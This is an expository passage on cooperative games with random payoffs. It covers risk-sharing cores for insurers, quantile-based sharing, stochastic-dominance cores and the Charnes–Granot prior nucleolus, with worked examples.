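These formulas require finite expectations. Suijs and colleagues give the example of an insurer whose loss is exponentially distributed with a mean above its tolerance. Its expected utility is minus infinity, so it would pay any price to get rid of the loss. A pool whose total tolerance exceeds that mean can carry the same loss at a finite cost.

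### Why dependence cannot empty the core

Write W(X, τ) = −τ log E[exp(−X/τ)], so that v(S) = W(X_S, τ_S). Merging two groups never lowers the total, because each could keep its own result:

W(X + X′, τ + τ′) ≥ W(X, τ) + W(X′, τ′).

Also, W(tX, tτ) = tW(X, τ) for any t > 0. For any balancing weights λ, therefore,

Σ λ_S v(S) = Σ W(λ_S X_S, λ_S τ_S) ≤ W(X_N, τ_N) = v(N),

and the core is nonempty. The argument has the same form as the one for newsvendors, except that each insurer now divides its tolerance among the coalitions as well as its business.

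Baton and Lemaire proved that a core exists when claims are independent. Zhang, Fang and Xu (2018) extended the result to claims with any form of dependence in *Core of the Reinsurance Market with Dependent Risks*. In *Dynamic stochastic cooperative reinsurance strategy in a continuous time model*, Wu, Guo and Bai (2017) also found a nonempty core for insurers with exponential utility who share risks continuously over time.

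Dependence does affect how much there is to share. Take three insurers with τ = 1 whose results are jointly normal with mean 0 and variance 4. A coalition's worth is then minus its total variance divided by twice the number of its members:

| Coalition | Independent results | Identical results | 1 and 2 opposite, 3 independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single insurer | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| {1,2} | −2 | −4 | 0 |
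| {1,3} or {2,3} | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| {1,2,3} | −2 | −6 | −2/3 |

If the three insurers' results are independent, pooling raises their total certainty equivalent from −6 to −2, a saving of 4. A split is stable if the members' certainty equivalents sum to −2 and none is above 0. If the results are identical, pooling saves nothing, and the only stable split leaves each insurer at −2, as it would be alone. Between these extremes, if every pair of results has correlation ρ, pooling saves 4(1 − ρ).

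In the last column, insurers 1 and 2 can cancel each other's risk completely. They will take on part of insurer 3's risk only if their certainty equivalents add up to at least 0. Insurer 3's certainty equivalent is therefore between −2 and −2/3.

### Who gets the saving

Baton and Lemaire give an example with three companies whose risk aversions, the inverses of their tolerances, are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Their claims are independent and have the same gamma distribution, with mean 1.2 and variance 1.25. On their own, the companies find their claims as bad as sure payments of 1.44, 1.88 and 1.27. When they pool their claims, the equivalent sure payments total 3.73, which is 0.86 less than the total without pooling.

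Company 3 has two thirds of the total tolerance, so it takes two thirds of every claim and the others pay it for doing so. The core determines how much they can pay. The last two columns show two particular rules:

| Company | Share of every claim | Stable side payments | Zero-utility premiums | State prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/9 | pays 0.388 to 0.610 | pays 0.415 | pays 0.430 |
| 2 | 1/9 | pays 0.818 to 1.469 | pays 0.829 | pays 0.860 |
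| 3 | 2/3 | receives 1.220 to 1.448 | receives 1.244 | receives 1.290 |

The zero-utility premium for a risk is the payment that leaves whoever takes on the risk as well off as before. In *Stochastic Cooperative Games in Insurance and Reinsurance*, Suijs, De Waegenaere and Borm (1996) studied a model that includes individual policyholders as well as insurers, and proved that these premiums give an allocation in the core when losses are built from independent exponential risks. Suijs (1999) extended this result to independent losses with any distribution in *Insurance Games*.

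In a pool of insurers alone, insurer i is left with W(X_i, τ_N) after paying its reinsurers and valuing the part it keeps. This is the certainty equivalent of its own business at the whole pool's risk tolerance. With independent results, v(S) is the sum of W(X_i, τ_S) over the members of S. Certainty equivalents rise with tolerance, so this sum is at most what those members get in the full pool, and S cannot gain by leaving.

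But insurers gain only from the risks they hand over and earn nothing on those they accept. In the example, company 2 saves 0.64, while company 3, which carries most of the claims, saves only 0.02. The split is stable because company 3 could do no better elsewhere, but it has little incentive to take part.

The other rule sets a price for money in each state. Flåm (2002), in *Pooling, Pricing and Trading of Risks*, proved that such prices give a core split whenever members' payoffs are concave and transferable and the prices exist. For exponential utility, the price is

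Z = exp(−X_N/τ_N) / E[exp(−X_N/τ_N)].

It averages 1 and is high when the pool does badly. Each insurer sells its own result to the pool for E[ZX_i] and buys back the fraction τ_i/τ_N of the total at the same prices. Its certainty equivalent is then

y_i = E[ZX_i] + τ_i K, where K = E[Z log Z].

To see that no coalition can do better, note that Z acts as a set of probability weights. Since the logarithm is concave,

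log E[exp(−X_S/τ_S)] = log E[Z exp(−X_S/τ_S − log Z)] ≥ E[Z(−X_S/τ_S − log Z)].

Multiplying by −τ_S gives v(S) ≤ E[ZX_S] + τ_S K = y(S), with equality for the grand coalition. In Baton and Lemaire's example, company 3 now saves 0.07, about three times as much as under the zero-utility premium, mostly at company 2's expense.

The price rule also works for dependent results, where zero-utility premiums can fail if insurers calculate them one risk at a time. In the last column of the earlier table, each insurer would charge 2/9 for taking a third of another's result. Each pays and receives two such premiums, so the premiums cancel out, leaving each insurer with a third of the pool's result and a certainty equivalent of −2/9. Insurers 1 and 2 then have a combined certainty equivalent of −4/9, but they could get 0 as a pair, so they leave. With state prices, the certainty equivalents are 2/9,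 2/9 and −10/9, and nobody leaves.

Suijs remarks at the end of his paper that his findings also hold if the covariance matrix of the losses is negative definite. That cannot be right as written, because the diagonal of a covariance matrix contains variances, which are never negative. Ruling out positive correlation would not be enough either, since no two insurers in this example have positively correlated results.

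The three insurers also have exactly the same distribution of results, yet insurer 3 has to pay the other two. According to Flåm, Karl Borch concluded in 1962 that risks can hardly have linear prices based only on their own distributions. With normal results, y_i can be written as

y_i = μ_i − Cov(X_i, X_N)/τ_N + τ_i Var(X_N)/(2τ_N²),

so what matters is how an insurer's result moves with the total.

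Flåm describes a process by which members can reach the best division for the whole group without anyone calculating it centrally. At each step, two randomly chosen members meet and exchange a small amount of state-dependent claims. In each state, the claim moves towards the member who values an extra unit more. The exchanges lead to the best division if the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

### Policyholders in the same game

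The insurance games of Suijs, De Waegenaere and Borm, in which individuals and insurers are all players, also have a nonempty core. Insurers can take on any other player's risks, but individuals can bear only their own. It is therefore best to divide an insurer's losses among the insurers alone, in proportion to their risk tolerance, and an individual's loss among the insurers and that individual.

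Their example has two drivers and three car insurers with tolerances of about 3,000, 10,000 and 4,000 dollars. One driver, who owns a sports car, has a tolerance of 4,000 dollars and expects a loss of 2,000. Uninsured, he finds the risk as bad as a sure loss of 2,770 dollars. In the best division, he keeps 4/21 of any loss and the insurers take the rest. Their zero-utility premiums total 1,700 dollars, and their share of the loss averages 1,619. Paying these premiums and keeping his share of the risk is as bad for him as a sure loss of 2,100 dollars, so he gains 670 dollars.

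Suijs and colleagues observe that the insurers gain nothing from selling the sports-car driver a policy at these premiums, and suggest looking for premiums that benefit both sides. In this example, the core contains such premiums. The insurers could charge him up to about 2,370 dollars, at which point he would gain nothing from the policy, and no coalition would leave.

Even the most risk-tolerant insurer gains about 3,350 dollars from the reinsurance pool under the zero-utility premiums, far more than it could make from one driver. An insurer that left with the driver to undercut the others would therefore lose more than it gained, so the threat to leave does not protect the driver.

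Drivers have more bargaining power if they can share risks among themselves. A group S of drivers would then pay at most −v(S) for full cover, because at any higher price it would do better to pool its own losses. The maximum for a merged group is never more than the sum of the maximums for its parts. Suijs and colleagues use this property to explain why insurers might offer cheaper collective policies, even if the drivers would never set up a pool.

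### Members whose tolerance is unknown

This approach requires knowing each member's risk tolerance. In *Stochastic cooperative games of risk averse players and application to multiple newsvendors*, Ryzák and Černý (2024) look for ways to split the payoff without that information. They compare random payments by second-order stochastic dominance, where X dominates Y if every risk-averse person finds X at least as good as Y. In their version of the core, the total payment to each coalition must dominate what the coalition could earn by itself.

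For normal payoffs and linear sharing rules, X dominates Y exactly when its mean is at least as high and its variance no higher. Let d_i be player i's expected payment and r_i his fraction of the fluctuations, and let μ_S and σ_S be the mean and standard deviation of the worth of S. The conditions are

d(S) ≥ μ_S and r(S)σ_N ≤ σ_S for every coalition S.

The first set of conditions describes the core of the expected game. The second describes the core of a cost game with costs σ_S/σ_N, restricted to nonnegative shares. The two sets have no variables in common, so a split of this kind exists exactly when both games have such core splits. For uniform distributions, the expected game and the game of lowest possible worths must both have nonempty cores, but that is enough only under a further condition, such as convexity of the lowest-worth game.

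The guarantee can rule out trades that would benefit every member. In the earlier example with three insurers, 1 and 2 have opposite results. All expected values are 0, so every d_i must be 0. Since σ is 0 for the pair {1,2}, r_1 and r_2 must also be 0. Insurers 1 and 2 cancel out their risks, and insurer 3 keeps all of its own. With τ = 1, their certainty equivalents are 0, 0 and −2, for a total of −2, although the group could reach −2/3. All three would gain if insurer 3 paid the others a suitable fee to take two thirds of its risk. But whatever the fee, a cautious enough insurer would refuse it and a nearly risk-neutral one would not pay it, so a rule meant to suit every degree of caution excludes the trade.

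### Other utility functions and Uhan's theorem

Even when everyone's risk tolerance is known, the reduction to an ordinary game can fail if adding a sure payment does not raise a member's certainty equivalent by the same amount. Suppose two partners will have either 100 or 900 to share, with equal probability, and no other money. One maximises the expected square root of his payment and the other the expected logarithm of hers. His certainty equivalent is 400 if he takes everything, and hers is 300 if she does. The largest total of certainty equivalents is therefore at least 400. But the partners cannot divide 400 as 50 for him and 350 for her, because hers cannot exceed 300, so no single number describes what they can achieve.

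A core can exist even when a coalition's worth cannot be expressed as a single certainty equivalent. Suppose that risk-averse insurers have any concave utility functions and can sign state-contingent contracts. Given a balanced collection of coalitions, each with a contract for its members, the grand coalition can pay each insurer the average of its payments under these contracts, using the balancing weights. These averages add up to X_N in every state because each insurer's result enters with total weight 1. By concavity, each insurer is at least as well off as under the contract it likes least. The grand coalition can therefore reach any utility levels that every coalition in the collection could reach for its own members. This is Scarf's condition, so a core exists under his usual technical assumptions.

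Suijs and Borm extended convex games to random payoffs and general preferences and proved that such games have a nonempty core. Grabisch and Lorenzini note that, unlike in ordinary games, the splits built by order of arrival can all be stable even if the game is not convex.

Uhan proved a more general existence result for cautious members in *Stochastic linear programming games with concave preferences* (2013). In these games, the players sign a state-contingent contract before the state is known, and a linear programme then determines each coalition's payoff. Each player has a concave monetary utility functional, which means that his certainty equivalent satisfies the condition on sure payments and that the certainty equivalent of the average of two random payments is at least the average of their certainty equivalents. The core of these games is nonempty, and in some circumstances an algorithm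 can find a stable contract efficiently.

A short argument shows why, if the game has a core in every state, as it does when coalitions simply pool resources in a linear programme. Let Y_i^S be player i's payment under the contract that attains v(S). Pay each player

Y_i = Σ λ_S Y_i^S,

where the sum runs over the coalitions that contain i. In state ω, these payments add up to Σ λ_S v_ω(S), which is at most v_ω(N), so the grand coalition can afford them. By concavity, m_i(Y_i) ≥ Σ λ_S m_i(Y_i^S). Adding this up over the players gives v(N) ≥ Σ λ_S v(S), and the theorem on certainty equivalents does the rest.

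Uhan's applications include inventory pooling, and a small change extends the argument to the newsvendors. If coalition S would order q_S, the grand coalition can order Σ λ_S q_S. In every state, its cost is then at most the weighted sum of the smaller coalitions' costs. Shops that share stock therefore have a stable contract even if they are cautious to different degrees. The contract may have to specify payments for each state, because an average of linear sharing rules for different coalitions need not be a linear sharing rule for the total.

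A later paper, *Dynamic Linear Programming Games with Risk-Averse Players*, extends the model to several periods, in which members update their risk measures as they learn more. It shows that a split is in a sequential version of the core exactly when it satisfies a finite list of inequalities.

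## A sale at an unknown price: members who judge by a quantile

Insurers gain by spreading a risk among themselves, but people who judge a payment by one of its quantiles can be worse off when they do the same. A loss may be too rare for any of them to count when each bears only their own, but once they share losses, each may bear part of one often enough for it to matter.

A member with level α, a number between 0 and 1, values a random payment X at its α-quantile,

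u_α(X) = sup{t : P(X ≤ t) ≤ α}.

For α = 1/2, the quantile is the median. Suijs and colleagues mention insurers who set premiums in this way. In *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017) call the quantile Value-at-Risk and describe it as one of the two most common risk measures used in finance and insurance. Fixed promises can also be based on quantiles, but there the quantile sets the size of the promise.

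A member with a lower α is more cautious than one with a higher α, but no level makes a member risk-averse in the absolute sense. For example, an asset that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1 loses 0.1 on average. A member with α = 0.15 still values it at 1, because the loss is too unlikely to affect his quantile, while a member with α = 0.05 values it at −10.

### Choosing a plan and someone to bear the risk

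In the model of Suijs and colleagues, each coalition S chooses an action a from a set A_S, which produces a random payoff X_S(a). The members agree on the action and a linear sharing rule before they know the outcome. In one application, the members own uncertain amounts of raw material and have to commit to a production plan. They earn the plan's full revenue if the material suffices and nothing otherwise. Other applications include choosing a joint portfolio and ordering jobs of unknown length on a machine.

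Suppose two members can make either a small batch worth 10 or a large one worth 30. Their material will cover the small batch with probability 0.95 and the large one with probability 0.6. A member with α = 0.1 values the small batch at 10 and the large one at 0, while a member with α = 0.5 values them at 10 and 30. The best plan is to make the large batch, give all the revenue to the member with α = 0.5, and have him pay the other a fixed sum.

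This is true in general. Under a linear rule, member i receives d_i + r_i X, which he values at d_i + r_i u_{α_i}(X). The transfers d_i sum to zero, so the members' values add up to

Σ r_i u_{α_i}(X),

a weighted average of their separate valuations of the whole payoff. It is largest when all the weight is on the highest valuation. The members with the highest α always have that valuation, so they can carry all the risk, and the coalition's worth is

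v(S) = max over a in A_S and i in S of u_{α_i}(X_S(a)).

Suijs and colleagues (1999) proved that the game with linear rules and quantile preferences has a nonempty core exactly when Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for all balancing weights λ. Their proof uses a variant of Farkas' lemma, which characterizes when a system of linear inequalities has a solution. The theorem also follows from the reduction by certainty equivalents, since a sure extra payment raises a quantile by exactly that amount. If all payoffs are certain, the theorem becomes the Bondareva–Shapley theorem.

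### The sale

In Suijs and colleagues' example, players 1 and 2 each own a copy of the same technology, and player 3 owns a resource. Making the product takes the resource and one copy of the technology. The product will sell at a price X that is uniform on [0, 6]. The coalitions {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2,3} therefore each earn X, and every other coalition earns 0. There is only one action, so the players just have to agree on a split.

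If all three have the same level α, they all value the price at 6α. In the ordinary game, v is then 6α for the three coalitions that can produce and 0 for the rest. Players 1 and 3 can get 6α without player 2, so player 2 gets at most 0. He can also get 0 alone, so he gets exactly 0. Player 1 gets 0 for the same reason, so the only core split is (0, 0, 6α).

Many different contracts have these values. For any fractions r_1, r_2 and r_3, players 1 and 2 can receive r_1(X − 6α) and r_2(X − 6α), and player 3 the rest. In effect, player 3 sells shares in the revenue at a rate of 6α for the whole. With α = 1/6 the rate is 1, although the revenue averages 3. If each player ends up with a third of the revenue, players 1 and 2 each pay 1/3 for a share worth 1 on average. Each gains 2/3 on average but values the deal at 0, because the probability of losing money is 1/6. If the players were risk-neutral,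 player 3 would get this gain too, since player 3 receives the entire average revenue of 3 in the expected game.

Now let the levels be α = (1/2, 1/3, 1/3). Player 1 values the price at 3, and players 2 and 3 value it at 2. So v({1,3}) = v(N) = 3 and v({2,3}) = 2. The conditions are:

- player 2 gets 0, because players 1 and 3 can earn the full 3 without him;
- player 1 gets between 0 and 1, because players 2 and 3 can earn 2 without him;
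- player 3 gets the rest, between 2 and 3.

In a stable split, only player 1 bears risk. If anyone else held a share of the revenue, the three values would add up to less than 3, and all three players could gain by moving that share to player 1. So player 1 buys the product for a price between 2 and 3 and keeps whatever it sells for. The lower limit is the most player 2 would bid. If player 2 also had a level of 1/2, their bidding would raise the price to 3.

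Player 2 gets nothing in either case, because a second copy of the technology is of no use and the players have no reason to divide the risk. Cautious players would have a reason to divide it. Suijs and colleagues tried exponential utility on the same sale and found no explicit condition for stability, but the calculation is short with certainty equivalents. Suppose each player has a risk tolerance of 1. If two players who can produce split the revenue equally, they have a total certainty equivalent of 2.30, while all three together have 2.52. Player 2 can therefore receive up to 0.22 for carrying a third of the risk, even though his technology adds nothing.

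### When pooling fails

Suppose that two players each own an asset like the one above, which pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, and that the two assets are independent. The total is 2 with probability 0.81, −9 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01. Both players have the same level α:

| α | Value of each asset to its owner | Sum of the two | Value of the pooled total |
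|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −10 | −20 | −9 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 2 | −9 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

At α = 0.15, each owner ignores the loss on his own asset because its probability, 0.1, is below α. But the probability that at least one asset fails is 0.19, which is above α, so the owners can't ignore a loss when they pool. Under any linear rule, the players' values then add up to −9, so at least one player gets less than the 1 he can have alone and leaves. More cautious players, with α = 0.05, gain from pooling, and less cautious players, with α = 0.20, neither gain nor lose.

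At α = 0.15 there is still a stable contract, under which each player keeps his own asset. It is not a linear rule, because when the total is −9 the payments depend on whose asset failed. Neither player can do better alone, and they cannot both do better together. For both to do better, each would have to value his payment at more than 1, so each would receive 1 or less with probability at most 0.15. Both would then receive more than 1 with probability at least 0.7, which is impossible because the total never exceeds 2.

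By the same reasoning, whatever contract a group of quantile judges signs, their values add up to at most the quantile of the total at the level Σ α_i. Embrechts and colleagues proved this inequality and showed that a suitable contract attains the bound if the levels sum to less than 1. Under such a contract, each member takes the losses in a different set of bad states, and each set is just unlikely enough for that member to ignore.

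Suppose all three players have α = 0.1. Under linear rules, a pair that can produce is worth 0.6, and so is the trio. With unrestricted contracts, such a pair is worth the price's 0.2-quantile, 1.2, and the trio is worth its 0.3-quantile, 1.8. Players 1 and 2 can now each get as much as 0.6. For example, the three can agree on promised sums of 0.3 for player 1, 0.3 for player 2 and 1.2 for player 3. Player 1 covers any shortfall if the price is below 0.6, player 2 covers it between 0.6 and 1.2, and player 3 covers it between 1.2 and 1.8. At higher prices, player 3 also keeps the surplus. Each player then gets at least the promised sum with probability 0.9. Player 2's technology is still redundant, but including him raises the trio's value because he too can accept a shortfall with probability 0.1.

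In *Pairwise counter-monotonicity*, Lauzier, Lin and Wang (2023) consider three or more members who judge by a quantile and share a continuously distributed total. They prove that if no member's payment ever falls when the total rises, another contract is always better for some members and worse for none. Every linear rule meets this condition, so the stable splits of the sale are stable only if the players cannot write more elaborate contracts. Members with exponential utility, by contrast, can do no better than fixed fractions.

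The elaborate contracts are sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. In the sale with promises, if the probability of a price below 0.6 turns out to be 0.11 instead of 0.10, player 1's quantile drops from 0.3 to about −1. According to Embrechts and colleagues, an optimal division that is robust to such errors generally exists only if no member judges by a quantile. They also warn regulators who set capital requirements by quantiles that firms can lower the requirements by passing risks around.

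Unrestricted contracts can also destroy stability. Suppose the levels are (1/2, 1/3, 1/3), which add up to more than 1. The players can divide the possible prices into three ranges, each with probability 1/3, and have a different player pay the other two a million each in each range. Every player then receives about a million with probability 2/3 and ignores the remaining third. All three would prefer a larger payment, so they can improve on any contract, and none is stable.

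Lower levels do not guarantee a stable contract either. Suppose any two of three players earn 2 together, except with probability 0.2, when they earn nothing. No two pairs fail at once. The trio earns 3 if no pair fails and 2 otherwise, and a single player earns nothing. If α = 0.1 for everyone, a pair can split its failures between its two members, so that each receives 1 except with probability 0.1. Each pair is then worth 2, so a stable contract would require the trio to be worth at least 3. But the trio earns more than 2 only with probability 0.4, so it is worth 2.

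Yet the core of this game is nonempty in every state. If no pair fails, the players can take 1 each, and if one pair fails, the remaining player can take the whole 2. If the members' certainty equivalents were concave, this would guarantee a stable contract, by the averaging argument behind *Stochastic linear programming games with concave preferences*. But quantiles are not concave, and averaging several contracts can leave a member with more frequent losses than any one of those contracts would.

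### Objections that everyone would share

The players in these examples know one another's levels exactly. Suijs and colleagues also consider a comparison that requires no such knowledge. X dominates Y in the first-order sense if

P(X ≤ t) ≤ P(Y ≤ t) for every t,

with a strict inequality for at least one t. Anyone who prefers more money to less then prefers X, whatever his attitude to risk. A coalition now blocks only if every member's new payment dominates his old one. Many pairs of payments are not comparable in this way, so blocking is much harder and the core usually grows.

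In the sale, a linear rule pays each player an amount that is uniform between his payment at price 0 and his payment at price 6. One such payment dominates another if neither end of its range is lower and at least one is higher. If player 1 would not make money even at a price of 6, he does better by leaving with 0, unless he always gets 0 anyway. If he never loses money and sometimes gains, players 2 and 3 can drop him and divide his gains. A split is therefore stable if players 1 and 2 each either always get 0, or lose money at price 0 and make money at price 6. Player 3 gets the rest.

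One stable split has player 1 pay player 3 a fixed 5.94 and keep the revenue. Player 1 loses 2.94 on average and has a 1/100 chance of gaining, by at most 0.06. He still cannot block the split, because he would give up that chance by leaving. Suijs and colleagues object that the split is credible only if player 1 is extremely fond of risk. Under the dominance test, it would be stable even if he were risk-averse, which they consider unlikely.

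The objection is sound, because a player can prefer another payment to his own even when neither dominates the other. This core excludes a split only if all conceivable players would share an objection to it, so it is more useful for ruling splits out than for choosing one. For example, it allows players 1 and 2 to buy a third of the revenue each, one for 4/3 and the other for 2/3. If each player ends up with a third, no quantile levels make this split stable, because all three players would need the same level and the two buyers would then pay the same price.

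Suijs and colleagues state that the dominance core contains every split that is stable for quantile judges, and Grabisch and Lorenzini repeat the claim. It holds for the sale but not in general, because one payment can dominate another without having a higher quantile. Suppose player 1 earns 1 or 2 with equal probability, whether alone or with player 2, and player 2 earns nothing alone. With α = 1/4, player 1 values his earnings at 1, so giving him a sure 1 and player 2 the rest, which is 0 or 1, is stable for quantile judges. Under dominance, player 1 leaves, because alone he never gets less than 1 and gets 2 half the time.

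### Second-order dominance

If the members are known to be risk-averse, the natural way to compare payoffs is second-order dominance, which Ryzák and Černý use. Player 1 would then reject the odd split of the sale, because every risk-averse person prefers a sure 0 to a gamble that loses 2.94 on average.

The core of Ryzák and Černý requires each coalition's total payment to dominate the coalition's own worth, which is a stronger condition than the absence of objections. The two conditions would be equivalent if every pair of payments could be ranked. Dominance leaves some pairs unranked, so a coalition may have no better option even though its payment doesn't dominate its worth. Fernández, Puerto and Zafra (2002), in *Cores of Stochastic Cooperative Games with Stochastic Orders*, also found that comparing random worths in this way leads to two different notions of the core.

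Under the stronger demand, the sale has exactly one stable split. Players 1 and 3 together must receive at least 3 on average, so player 2 receives at most 0 on average. His payment must also dominate a sure 0, so it is never negative. He therefore always gets 0, as does player 1, and player 3 keeps the whole price and bears all the risk.

Actual risk-averse players might not accept this. With exponential utility and a tolerance of 1, player 3 values the uncertain price at 1.79. If he sold half of it to player 1 for a fixed 0.9, his position would be worth 2.05 and player 1's 0.25, so the two would leave the grand coalition. The test of Ryzák and Černý compares coalitions' totals and leaves out what members can gain by dividing a risk among themselves. A split that passes the test may therefore still be blocked in the sense of Suijs and colleagues.

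There may also be no split that passes, for reasons that have little to do with caution. Ryzák and Černý give an example with three players and uniform worths. The lowest possible worth is 3 for {1,2}, {2,3} and the trio, and 0 for everyone else. On average, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 5, 2 and 5 alone, and the trio earns 12, so the expected payments must be (5, 2, 5). But when the trio earns just 3, {1,2} and {2,3} must each receive at least 3, so player 2 has to get all of it. He would then receive more in the worst state than on average, which is impossible if his share of the total is nonnegative.

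A negative fraction solves the problem. If player 2's payment falls by 1/9 for every unit the trio earns, he gets 3 in the worst state and 1 in the best. Negative fractions do not always suffice, though Ryzák and Černý state that they do for uniform worths if the expected game and the lowest-worth game both have cores. Both cores still exist if player 2's average is 1 instead of 2 and the trio's is 11, but his payment would then have to fall from 3 in the worst state to −1 in the best, and alone he never earns less than 0. No other fractions work either.

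Ryzák and Černý's main application is to newsvendors who divide the actual profit in fixed fractions, without transfers. They assume that each coalition orders the quantity that maximises its expected profit and that its total demand is uniformly distributed. The second assumption is restrictive because the sum of independent uniform demands is not uniform. They derive two conditions for a stable split, which they interpret as protection against fluctuations in demand and as the quality of the market. Put more simply, a coalition's fraction of the joint profit must give it at least what it would earn alone, both in the worst case and on average.

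For example, suppose two shops buy at 1 and sell at 2, and their demands always rise and fall together. Demand is uniform between 0 and 20 at shop 1 and between 15 and 25 at shop 2. In the worst case, shop 1 loses 10 and shop 2 earns 10, so their joint profit is 0. Any fraction of that is also 0, which is less than the 10 shop 2 earns alone, so shop 2 stays out. Ryzák and Černý leave transfers out of this application because they found the resulting conditions hard to interpret, but a transfer is enough here. If shop 1 pays shop 2 a fixed 10 and takes two thirds of the joint profit, each shop earns what it would have earned alone, whatever the demand.

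## Promises made before the value is known

Under a sharing rule, members know how their payments will depend on the outcome, but not how much they will get. Abraham Charnes and Daniel Granot introduced the first model of random worth in 1973. In their model, the group instead promises each member a fixed sum and adjusts the sums once it knows the total.

Let F_S(t) be the probability that v(S) is at most t. Worths are never negative in this model. The grand coalition picks a level α between 0 and 1 and promises its members nonnegative sums x_1, …, x_n that add up to the α-quantile of v(N):

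x(N) = min{t : F_N(t) ≥ α}.

If v(N) has a continuous distribution, the group can keep these promises with probability 1 − α. At α = 1/2 the promises add up to the median of v(N), so the group falls short half the time. The whole group has a single α, which only determines how much it promises, whereas in the sale a member's α described his own attitude to risk.

### The least disputed promise

Charnes and Granot chose among the possible promises by adapting the nucleolus, which David Schmeidler had introduced in 1969 for games with sure payments. The excess of a coalition S is v(S) − x(S), the amount it would gain by leaving. The nucleolus is the split that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. No coalition has a positive excess under a core split, so the nucleolus belongs to the core whenever the core is nonempty. The nucleolus exists even when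 the core is empty. If each pair earns 60 and the trio earns 80, for example, the nucleolus is the equal split, and each pair would gain 6.67 by leaving. Under any other split, some pair would gain more.

With random worths, Charnes and Granot measured dissatisfaction by a probability instead:

e(S, x) = 1 − F_S(x(S)).

The excess of a coalition S is the chance that S would earn more alone than the grand coalition has promised it. The prior nucleolus is the promise that makes the largest of these chances as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. If the distribution is continuous, the grand coalition's excess is 1 − α however the promised total is divided, so it can be ignored when comparing promises.

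Suppose that single players earn nothing, while the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} earn uniform amounts on [0, 8], [0, 6] and [0, 4]. The trio earns a uniform amount on [0, 12] and promises the median, 6. If all three pairs have the same excess e, their promised totals are 8(1 − e), 6(1 − e) and 4(1 − e). These add up to 18(1 − e). They also add up to 12, because each player belongs to two pairs. So e = 1/3, and the pairs' totals are 16/3, 4 and 8/3. Subtracting each total from 6 gives the third player's share, and the promise is

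x = (10/3, 2, 2/3).

To bring one pair's excess below 1/3, the trio would have to promise that pair more and some other pair less, which would raise the other pair's excess above 1/3.

The same calculation works for other continuous distributions. A coalition has an excess of at most e exactly when its promised total is at least the (1 − e)-quantile of its worth. One can therefore treat these quantiles as deterministic worths, set the grand coalition's worth to x(N), and lower e until the game stops being balanced.

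### Existence and uniqueness

Grabisch and Lorenzini report that the prior nucleolus always exists. For continuous distributions, this holds because the possible promises form a closed and bounded set and the excesses change continuously with the promise.

*Cooperative Games in Stochastic Characteristic Function Form* (Granot, 1977) shows that the promise with the best list of excesses is unique if the distribution functions are strictly increasing. Suppose two different promises both had the best list. At the promise halfway between them, each coalition's excess is at most the larger of its two original excesses, and strictly smaller if the two promises give the coalition different totals. The halfway promise would then have a better list than both, which is impossible.

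This argument needs only enough coalitions for their totals to determine every player's promise. In the example, single players always have an excess of zero, but the totals of the three pairs are enough. Uniqueness can fail where the distribution functions are flat. At α = 5/6, the trio promises a total of 10, and both (6, 4, 0) and (4, 4, 2) give every pair at least as much as it could ever earn. Every pair's excess is then zero, so the prior nucleolus contains both promises and many others.

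Granot also characterised the prior nucleolus as the solution to a finite sequence of nonlinear programmes. The calculation is short when worths are uniformly distributed, but Doan and Nguyen (2014), in *Robust Stable Payoff Distribution in Stochastic Cooperative Games*, describe it as extremely difficult in general because the programmes have exponentially many nonlinear constraints. They also object that the prior nucleolus requires the full distribution of every coalition's worth, which means more than a million distributions for 20 players.

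### Settling up

If the trio earns 9, it has 3 more than it promised. Granot suggests keeping the ratios between the promises, so each player gets one and a half times the promised amount, and the payments are (5, 3, 1). If the trio earns only 3, each player gets half the promised amount. Proportional cuts never leave a player with a negative payment, whereas taking an equal 1 from everybody would leave player 3 with −1/3, so he would have to pay to have taken part.

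In *Coalitional and Chance-Constrained Solutions to n-Person Games, II*, Charnes and Granot (1977) developed a more elaborate second stage, in which the players modify the promises in a way acceptable to all. According to Grabisch and Lorenzini, the aim is to make the change that raises the fewest objections. Charnes and Granot also verified that their solutions exist.

Granot's adjustment turns the promises into a linear sharing rule without transfers. In the example, the players receive 5/9, 1/3 and 1/9 of whatever the trio earns. These fractions are the same for every α up to 3/4, so the amount the trio promises does not affect anyone's final payoff.

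It does affect the excesses, though. At α = 3/4 the trio promises 9, and each pair's share is the most the pair could ever earn alone. Every pair's excess falls from 1/3 to zero, even though the final payments are unchanged and the trio now keeps its promise only one time in four. A low excess may therefore just mean that the group has promised money it is unlikely to have.

### Objections between players

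Granot also adapted two solutions based on arguments between individual players. In the ordinary bargaining set, player i objects to player j by proposing a coalition that includes i but not j, and payments that make all its members better off. In Granot's version, player i names a coalition without j that is more likely than the grand coalition to deliver what its members were promised, and proposes no new payments. Player j can counter with a coalition that leaves out i. A promise belongs to the prior bargaining set if every objection can be countered. Granot's version also covers players who start out in separate groups and object only to members of their own group.

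In the example, the trio can keep its promise with probability 1/2. Under the prior nucleolus, each pair could pay its members' promised sums with probability 1/3, so nobody has an objection. Nobody objects to an equal promise of 2 each either, because players 1 and 2 could earn the 4 they need with probability 1/2, which is no better than the trio's chance, and the other pairs are less likely to succeed.

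For continuous distributions, a promise gives nobody grounds to object exactly when

x(S) ≥ the α-quantile of v(S), for every coalition S.

These promises form the core of the game in which each worth is replaced by its α-quantile, and this core may be empty. If the distribution functions are also strictly increasing, this is the same ordinary game as the one for quantile judges who all have level α and use linear rules.

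The prior kernel is more restrictive. Player i's claim against player j is the highest excess among coalitions that include i and exclude j. In the kernel, any two players have equal claims against each other, unless the player with the smaller claim already gets only what he could get alone. The equal promise is not in the kernel, because player 1's claim against player 3 is 1/2, from {1,2}, while player 3's claim against player 1 is zero, from {2,3}. The prior nucleolus is in the kernel, because all three pairs have an excess of 1/3.

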